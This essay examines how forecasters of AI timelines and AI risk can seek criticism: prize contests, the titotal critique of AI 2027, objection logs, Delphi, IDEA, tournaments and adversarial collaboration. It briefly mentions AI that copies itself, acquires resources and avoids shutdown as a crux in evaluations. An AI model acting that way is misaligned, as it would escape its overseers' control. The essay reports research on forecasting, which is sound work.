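Contests can attract critics the forecaster would not have thought to invite. In September 2022, the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for such criticism. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed the beliefs the fund wanted people to challenge, with probabilities given by Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund.

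| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Prize of $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| Extinction or a similar loss through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the first or third probability below 3% or above 75%. The fund defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Few forecasters have told critics so exactly what they believed and how far their estimates would have to move to change their plans.

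The contest's weakness was that the fund's staff would judge whether entries had changed their own minds. The fund acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters could recommend $200,000 prizes for strong entries that the staff had passed over. But the panel would see only a selection of the entries that had attracted votes or nominations, and the staff also planned to rely on people they trusted to point out entries that deserved attention, so an outsider would probably have needed insiders' approval to get a serious reading.

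Nobody found out how well the contest would have worked. FTX went bankrupt within two months, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran its own contest so that the entrants' work would not go to waste, offering $225,000 for six essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the risk if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges, an anonymous panel of its staff, gave probabilities from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043. No prize depended on moving a judge's probability past a set threshold. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the ideas behind them, so an essay could win without changing any judge's probability.

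### Who should judge

Thorstad, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected to the contest's judging panel in the comments on Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. He argued that a foundation would normally put at most one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the rest with established scientists and other specialists. Like-minded people tend to reinforce their shared views, and judges from the same group may reward arguments they already find natural.

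Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with Open Philanthropy's basic worldview, and thought the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But the contest was meant to change the staff's thinking, and an outside judge would find it harder to represent their point of view. Another commenter added that Open Philanthropy would gain nothing from an essay whose arguments convinced an outside judge but not its staff.

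Schukraft was right that only the staff could report whether their own views had changed. Thorstad's objection is stronger when applied to choosing which arguments the staff must answer. A contest can separate these two tasks by having outside judges pick the strongest objections and requiring the forecaster to publish a reply to each, whether or not the objection changes the forecast.

### What the contest produced

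*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners from 135 entries, five of which were about risk. The other, an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, was about timelines. It argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was further away than many insiders thought. Matthew Barnett replied that investors might respond to news of transformative AI by saving more, which would push interest rates down.

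Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated existential risks. The institute had not entered the contest, but Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft answered that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much overall. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a panellist's estimate or clarified an idea, and nobody from Open Philanthropy replied in the thread. The judges had said they did not agree with everything in the winning essays, but they had not said which parts they accepted. Zvi complained that readers therefore could not tell which points had been useful, and he expected most of the effort to be wasted. He had already written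 a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates but had not thought of entering it in the contest.

The lack of movement could mean that the judges' views were sound, that the critics were weak or that the judges were stubborn. Readers could have told these explanations apart more easily with a paragraph about each winner that covered which claim the judges accepted, which they rejected and how their estimates moved.

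The prizes averaged about $1,700 per entry, but at least 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. Like unpaid reviewing, a contest with those odds will appeal mainly to people who already care about the subject. Contests are therefore better for finding unknown writers near the community than for hearing from people far outside it.

### Private feedback on *AI 2027*

Before publishing *AI 2027*, its authors sent drafts to many people. Kokotajlo said that about a hundred of them, from companies, non-profits, universities and government, gave feedback. He also said that Gary Marcus read a draft and liked it, as did Dean Ball, a policy writer who then expected AGI later than the authors did.

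A climate researcher on LessWrong thought *AI 2027* needed more outside review because it sought so much publicity. Climate scientists have also published disaster scenarios, generally after much more outside review. The researcher suggested that experts, including critics of short timelines, either vouch for the work before its release or publish commentaries alongside it, so that readers could see the main disagreements. Kokotajlo thought *AI 2027* was far more rigorous than other AI scenarios, but said publishing critiques alongside a scenario was a good idea that the group might try in future.

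Private comments may well have improved *AI 2027*, but readers could not see which objections the authors had heard or how they had answered them. Readers also could not tell whether someone who had "given feedback" had checked the model or only read part of the story.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the code and written explanation of the scenario's timelines model. Before publishing, titotal asked Lifland to check the draft for factual errors.

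The model started from AI that could complete tasks taking a human 15 minutes, and calculated when the length of these tasks would reach the level of a superhuman coder. The authors gave a weight of 40–45% to a version in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

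However many doublings there are, the total time never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity at 45 months wherever it starts. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a task that would take a human ten years. If that means about 20,000 working hours, getting there from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, takes about 52 doublings but still only 45 months, so what AI can do today barely affects the date in this version of the model.

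Another critic, Peter Johnson, had told Lifland about the same problem. Lifland at first defended the model, then accepted that it behaved unreasonably when the starting point was very low. They had trouble understanding each other in writing, so they talked instead. They did not agree on everything, but after the conversation Lifland had several changes to make.

titotal also found other faults:

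- The authors argued that AI companies now release models sooner after training them, and counted this as a reason to expect accelerating progress. If anything, it suggests that some of the recent acceleration is an illusion.
- A graph that the authors had shared as a picture of their forecast did not come from the model.
- The authors described fitting a curve to results from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that they had chosen by judgement.
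- Two curves could fit the same METR data about equally well, yet one reached infinity by 2030 and the other predicted that AI would then be completing tasks of a few months.

The critique also contained a mistake. titotal had accused the AI 2027 team of leaving the RE-Bench dates out of their explanation, then found them in a table, corrected the post and apologised. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for sharing code and giving the team a chance to respond. But he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data, and that the word "bad" in the critique's title was unnecessary.

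### What the authors changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo soon posted a reply, thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for the errors. They agreed that the graph was misleading and removed the argument about release dates. But they still thought they should include important factors that had little data, and adjust the results by judgement. They argued that leaving such factors out would also be a guess, and that nobody had produced a better model.

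They also wrote at first that the criticisms would not significantly move their median, then added a note that a significant move now seemed plausible. Their full reply later that year, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reported that fixing all the problems titotal and Johnson had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. They still disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms and denied that the model was bad.

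A delay of 27 months matters a great deal to anyone planning around 2027, though it applies to only one of the project's two models, not the authors' overall forecast. The delay also shows why forecasters should rerun a model before saying how much an objection matters. Lifland's forecasts moved back towards 2027 in 2026 because of new evidence, but the original curve would still be faulty even if its conclusion turned out to be right.

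Revisions can also cause confusion. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in news reports about a newer model. To reduce the confusion, they changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo's. A dated table showing each author's old and new forecasts and the reason for the change would be easy for journalists to copy.

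### What to send and what to ask

A reviewer needs a short summary with numbered premises and exact definitions, as well as the full report, data and code. The summary should suit the reviewer's field. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety, and the researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. But the most persuasive text may not draw out the best objections, so the summary should also point out the steps the forecaster trusts least.

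Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will study it closely. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had experimented with the *AI 2027* simulation says they set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but didn't notice how strange it was. It is worth paying at least one reviewer to try extreme inputs, such as the 15-nanosecond start, and check whether the results still make sense.

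Carlsmith's report contained his own probabilities, but a forecaster can remove the numbers from the first version that reviewers see. The questionnaire could then ask:

1. How likely is the whole claim?
2. How likely is each premise if the earlier ones are true?
3. If multiplying those answers gives a different result from your first answer, which do you trust more, and why?
4. Which premise is weakest, and what is the best argument against it?
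5. Could the event happen even if one of the premises were false?
6. Are any facts, calculations or definitions wrong?

Once the reviewers have replied, the forecaster can send them the missing numbers and invite them to revise their answers. Keeping both sets shows how much the forecaster's reasoning changed their minds. Questions of value, such as whether a loss of human power would be a catastrophe, belong in a separate part of the questionnaire, because people who are good at predicting events have no special authority on values.

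### Pay, names and replies

A budget of $30,000 would cover twelve reviews at $2,000 each and twelve bounties of $500 for errors found by anyone else. The reviews guarantee that someone examines every premise, while the bounties reward people like titotal, who did the work uninvited and in spare time. A simple rule is to pay a bounty whenever a criticism leads to a correction in the text, data or code, so that the critic doesn't have to persuade the forecaster that the whole forecast is wrong.

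Reviewers should be able to sign their review or publish it anonymously. Some people will be franker without their name attached, especially if they might later want a grant from the forecaster's funder. But readers need to be told an anonymous reviewer's field and any ties to the community, since they can't look these up. If a reviewer refuses publication, as Carlsmith's economist did, the forecaster can ask to publish just the probabilities and one sentence about the main objection. If the reviewer refuses that too, the forecaster should at least mention that the review exists.

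Each side should see the other's text before publication, with perhaps two weeks to correct factual errors. The forecaster may reply to a review but not edit it, and the reviewer may add a short final answer. If the two still misunderstand each other after a couple of written exchanges, a call will often help, as it did for Lifland and Johnson. They should then write down what they agreed on so that other readers can benefit.

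### Keeping an objection log

An objection log is a public list of every distinct objection, each marked as accepted, rejected or open. A log of the exchange over *AI 2027* might have looked like this:

| Objection | Status | Action or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerating curve gives nearly the same date whatever AI can do today | Accepted in part | Lifland agreed that very low starting points gave unreasonable results |
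| The shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted | The authors apologised and promised to fix it |
| Faster releases are not evidence of accelerating progress | Accepted | The authors removed the argument |
| The simulation used judgement instead of the RE-Bench curve | Accepted in part | The authors agreed to explain this better, but defended using judgement |
| The model includes factors without enough data | Rejected | The authors thought leaving them out would make the forecast worse |
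| Progress may not accelerate without help from AI research tools | Open | Lifland gave acceleration a 45% chance |

When several reviewers make the same objection, the log should list it once with all their names. An objection shared by twelve reviewers is still one possible flaw, and listing it twelve times would make the forecast look weaker than it is. Objections that only sound alike should be listed separately, because a reply to the easier one could otherwise be mistaken for a reply to both.

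Every entry should also show how the forecast would change if the objection were correct, even when the forecaster rejects it. Lifland supplied such a figure for the last objection in the table. His updated models gave a roughly 25–40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. For someone confident that progress would not accelerate by itself, he thought the chance would be significantly lower but still above 10%. Readers who agree with the critic can then use the lower figure without rebuilding the model.

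The forecaster chooses each entry's status, but the critic should be able to add a line disputing it. Otherwise the forecaster could mark every awkward objection as rejected and the log would look complete. An open entry needs a review date and a note of what evidence would settle it. If the forecaster and the critic cannot agree on what that evidence would be, more written replies are unlikely to help.

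## Structured exchange between people who disagree

Lifland and Johnson made progress once they stopped writing to each other and talked. But in conversation, the most senior or most confident person can dominate, and people sometimes concede just to avoid conflict. Several methods limit these effects while keeping some of the benefits of contact. They differ mainly in how much contact they allow, from Delphi, where participants never learn who gave which answer, to adversarial collaboration, where opponents spend weeks working together.

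### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed Delphi in the 1950s to collect experts' judgements on military questions. A facilitator runs it in rounds:

1. Each participant answers the question privately and gives reasons.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary without names, usually the median, the spread and the main reasons.
3. Participants answer again in private, and those far from the median explain why.
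4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then reports the final median and spread.

When people first answer privately, they have no earlier speaker to follow, which prevents an information cascade. Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones, and lets famous researchers change their minds without embarrassment. The method also works with large groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used it with 272 experts from many countries.

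The main danger of structured exchange is that people move towards the median simply because it is the median. Suppose five forecasters expect transformative AI in 2030, 2034, 2040, 2046 and 2070. After seeing that the median is 2040, each moves halfway towards it, which gives 2035, 2037, 2040, 2043 and 2055. The range has halved from 40 years to 20, and the group looks much more united, but the median hasn't moved and nobody has learned anything about AI. If the true date is 2060, it was inside the group's range before the feedback and is outside it afterwards.

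Consistent with this pattern, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence narrows the spread of answers without improving accuracy. They asked students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times each. Students who saw other people's answers between attempts also became more confident.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that group averages became more accurate when each person saw the answers of a few others and nobody was at the centre of the network. People whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less, which moved the average closer to the truth. When everyone could see one central person's answer, the group moved towards it, whether it was right or wrong. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that, in most of them, the final round was more accurate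 than the average of the first answers.

These experiments used questions with known answers. They support using Delphi for timeline forecasts only if the people who hold firm are the ones who know most, which a forecaster can't check. Someone may hold firm because they have better evidence, or because they have defended the same date in public for years. The forecaster should publish the first-round answers beside the final ones and ask everyone who moves what changed their mind. If they say only that other people disagreed, the narrower spread of final answers is not new evidence.

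### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Researchers in Australia developed it for subjects such as ecology and biosecurity, where data are scarce and decisions are urgent. Participants make a private estimate, talk to each other, which Delphi doesn't allow, and then make a second private estimate.

1. **Investigate:** participants study the question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
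2. **Discuss:** the facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and participants compare evidence and interpretations.
3. **Estimate:** each participant privately gives a second set of values.
4. **Aggregate:** the facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best guess. They give their second estimates privately, so they don't have to go along with the group. In tests on questions with known answers, second estimates have usually been somewhat more accurate than first ones.

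For AI timelines, the discussion may be most useful for showing participants that they have answered different questions. Suppose one participant expects AI research to be automated in 2031 and another in 2048. They discover that the first was imagining AI that runs experiments chosen by people, and the second was imagining a laboratory with no human researchers. When both use the second definition, the first participant's date becomes 2036. The gap falls from 17 years to 12, although neither has changed their mind about AI. In a Delphi process, the misunderstanding could easily have lasted through every round.

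Discussion also gives confident speakers more influence. Insiders could follow the IDEA protocol perfectly and end up with better arguments for what they already believed, so it works best when participants start with different assumptions.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which nobody can yet measure for an event in 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, also paid participants for persuading others. It covered AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that policy debates often depend on unstated forecasts. The tournament was meant to make those forecasts explicit.

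The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on the various risks. They worked through four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Each mixed team read another team's summary of its reasoning before the final forecasts.

The early stages recorded people's independent impressions and let each side develop its case before meeting the other. The organisers kept the forecasts from every stage, so they could see when people changed their forecasts. They paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. They wanted to find out whether these skills were early signs of reliable long-range forecasting. Until they know, a good score for predicting opinions is weak evidence about AI, because a person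 can predict what a group believes even when the whole group is wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but both forecasts were too late.

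In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One had waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details. Teammates were mostly a dozen anonymous usernames whose notes were often hard to follow. Another had wanted calls because they could not remember ever having a really productive disagreement in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

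The experts who stayed to the end of the tournament may also have been unusual. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Spending months in a tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for most academics, so the experts who took part may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Because so many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, the "expert" median shouldn't be treated as the opinion of researchers in general.

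### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Adversarial collaboration requires more of participants than a tournament does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it out of frustration with debates in which opponents talked past each other. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* sets out four steps. Opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, gather that evidence together, and publish the result whoever it favours. Committing to a test in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

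People who disagree about what will happen by 2100 can't yet check who is right, but they can look for earlier events that both sides would treat as evidence. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to do this for the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a future in which AI took power but billions of people lived on.

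The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers then searched more widely.

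The organisers seem to have designed the project to fix what had gone wrong in the tournament. Participants debated for eight weeks on a private, moderated forum. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a call with a concerned participant, in which each had to summarise the other's view and then suggest cruxes. The project paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

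| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change they would have noticed without the project. Only one cited anything like an argument from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

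### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues compared four possible reasons why the groups disagreed:

- They had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen after 2030.
- They had different outlooks on the world that went beyond AI.

The evidence was moderately against the idea that the two groups misunderstood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents largely matched what the opponents had written themselves. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, although three members of the concerned group were not. Summarising an argument is still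 a fairly low standard, because a person can do it without seeing why the argument works.

The preparation was also uneven. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays and could question AI risk experts in three hour-long sessions. A forecaster copying this design should give the insiders an equally serious reading list, perhaps on the history of slow technological change, and let them question economists or engineers.

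Expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four. The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

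The groups were closer on some longer-term questions and much further apart on others, but their differences in outlook affected all of them. Sceptics started from the slow pace at which the world usually changes, and concerned participants from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This explains why METR's tests were the best crux, since they could make a theoretical danger observable to both groups.

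### How to measure a crux

A crux is useful if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change someone's forecast a lot. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it happens, the forecaster will lower the risk to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The average size of the move is

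0.2 × (25 − 6.2) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 25) = 7.5 percentage points

The two terms are equal, as they must be for any consistent forecaster, because today's 25% is already the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who expects the evidence to lower their forecast on average should lower it now.

The matching example for a sceptic starts at 1%. A different event, also with a 20% chance, would raise the risk to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%:

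0.2 × (3.37 − 1) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.41) = 0.9 percentage points

Counting points is a simple way to illustrate the idea, but Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions with a logarithmic measure, the **value of information**. They thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure is the expected fall in a person's uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is

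H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. For the concerned forecaster,

value of information = H(25%) − [0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%)]

Dividing the result by H(25%) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question should remove, about 5%. The same calculation for the sceptic gives more than 9%. The sceptic therefore has the better crux relative to their initial uncertainty, even though their forecast would move by far fewer points. These examples roughly match the best question for the median member of each group. Reports of a crux's value should specify the measure used.

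A low forecast also limits how much someone can expect to revise it. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that their forecast will later rise above 1%, because that alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%.

### When an answer brings two people together

Two people can learn a lot from an event and still disagree as much as before. The report therefore has a second measure, the **value of discrimination**, which is how much an answer would reduce their disagreement. Its example uses two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, and the METR question.

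| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the two possible gaps requires a single probability for the event. The report uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. The report's own figure is a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

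If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. On average they still converge, because METR will probably not find the abilities, and Yael would then worry less. The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a larger change than Blake's, but the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance of happening.

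Some simple algebra shows why good cruxes are rare. Let A and B be two people's current forecasts, with A the higher, and suppose they agree that an event has probability p. Their forecasts will be A₁ and B₁ if it happens, and A₀ and B₀ if it does not. The average difference between them afterwards is

p(A₁ − B₁) + (1 − p)(A₀ − B₀) = [pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀] − [pB₁ + (1 − p)B₀] = A − B

If two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened leaves the gap between their forecasts unchanged on average, in percentage points. An event can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about its likelihood. This makes the next few years less likely to settle the debate about extinction, because the tournament's experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts for many near-term developments. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that future tournaments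 should reward people for finding early-warning indicators, and this reasoning suggests looking for indicators whose likelihood the two sides disagree about.

Disputes about timelines may offer better cruxes, because people who predict different dates often also disagree about what will happen soon. Suppose an insider gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by 2032 and an outsider gives 20%. For their crux, they choose whether AI agents will, within a year, complete most of a set of week-long projects supplied by companies outside the AI industry.

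| | Insider | Outsider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Chance that the agents succeed | 50% | 20% | |
| If they succeed | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| If they fail | 45% | 15% | 30 points |

Either result brings them closer. The geometric mean of their odds again gives a one in three chance of success and an expected gap of about 32 points, down by a fifth. They should write down all eight probabilities before the test and check that each person's current forecast is the average of their later ones. In the 2023 project, participants gave only the forecasts they would hold if an event happened, and the organisers worked out the rest.

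### Trusting different people

For both sceptics and concerned participants, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5%. Concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, though this would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

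This can be reasonable, because someone who trusts a colleague's judgement will assume the colleague had a good reason for changing their mind. But it also means that a crux based on one side's experts may increase the disagreement between the groups. The clearest example was the question of whether alignment researchers would become less worried. If they did not, concerned participants would raise their own forecasts slightly, while most sceptics would ignore the result. For the median pair, the question widened the expected disagreement by about 10%.

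A forecaster should choose a measurable result over a vague milestone where possible. Otherwise, a panel that includes people named by each side should decide whether the milestone has been reached. A single respected researcher can make that decision only if both sides respect that person.

People can interpret even a measurable result differently. Participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Growth that fast would therefore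 support the concerned group's economic forecast without showing that they were right about risk.

### The same century, four centuries apart

Sceptics and concerned participants gave similar odds that powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant at 88%. The low risk estimates in this group therefore did not generally come from doubting that such AI was possible.

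The participants also said when, if ever, they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. The last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and real power over the world would require both. Society might also decide not to use the technology widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

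These two questions don't isolate the disagreement perfectly. Two people can both give about 90% by 2100 while one expects powerful AI in 2035 and the other in 2080. The question about displacement is also hard to interpret. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether it would cover people who followed the advice of trustworthy AI, or who gradually merged with machines. Participants who disagreed about whether these cases count could give dates centuries apart for the same future.

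A survey that one participant suggested found more agreement about harm over a longer period. It covered a group of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When the first bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

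The medians in a column need not add up to 100%. On these figures, the concerned group places the danger almost entirely in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years. Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing. The lesson for a timeline forecaster is to ask outsiders for at least two dates, one for when AI has the ability and another for when it changes who makes the decisions. An outsider might accept the forecaster's first date and still think the plans built on it are centuries early.

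### A joint statement

In November 2025, some of the best-known opponents on AI timelines tried a less formal exchange and described their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, while Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in an essay that AI would change society gradually, as earlier technologies had.

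*AI 2027* predicted that AI would radically transform the world within ten years and that progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected steady economic growth like that from earlier inventions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had explained why a middle ground was hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

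Even so, Kapoor and colleagues agreed on quite a lot. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, but thought it might well still fail at some routine tasks at the end of the decade. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, so safety could not depend on training alone, and AI should not control critical systems by itself. They supported transparency from AI developers, independent audits and governments able to follow AI development, and wanted to prevent AI from improving itself without anyone watching.

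The authors could support these policies without agreeing on a date. An audit is useful both to someone who fears an intelligence explosion in 2028 and to someone who mainly fears a faulty medical system. Readers can therefore infer little about either side's timeline from the agreement, and it would be a mistake to count Kapoor and Narayanan as partial converts to *AI 2027*. A statement of common ground also leaves out the points that divide its authors most. A timeline forecaster would learn more from a companion piece that listed those points, with each side's probabilities for events over the following two years.

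The statement and the 2023 collaboration suit different purposes. A group that needs to recommend a policy can start by writing down what both sides would support, and may never need to agree on the forecast. A group that needs a numerical forecast should look for questions on which the two sides expect different answers.

### What failing to converge means

The small change in views in the AI collaboration was fairly normal by the standard of adversarial collaborations between scientists, where beliefs often change little even when a decisive experiment is possible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in such projects whether they had been worth it. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Isch and colleagues write that scholars rarely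 gave up their original theory but often came away with a more precise idea of when it applied.

The results count against the idea that sceptics would become worried if they heard the arguments properly. These sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the case for concern, but their views hardly changed. Insiders who still claim that outsiders haven't understood need to say what a longer or better explanation would contain. The results count equally against the idea that insiders are worried only because they have never met a thoughtful critic.

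But 22 people can't represent everyone who disagrees about AI. The organisers looked for sceptics with forecasts below 1% and concerned people with forecasts above 10%. Some participants' first forecasts fell between those figures, but nobody was chosen to represent the middle, where the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey (5%) lies. People in the middle might have changed their forecasts more or found better cruxes. Concerned participants may also have had more reason to resist changing their minds. A safety researcher who went from 25% to 1% might have to rethink a career, while a sceptic who went up to 2% would have little to rethink. This could explain why the concerned group barely changed their forecasts, though the sceptics barely changed theirs either.

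The small effect of each crux is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institute points out that if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several events together might narrow the disagreement much more, but nobody asked participants what they would think if, for example, METR found dangerous abilities and AI also began writing and releasing its own software. The results also don't show that both sides are equally likely to be right, or that the truth lies between them. Philosophers disagree about whether well-informed people who keep disagreeing must be making a mistake.

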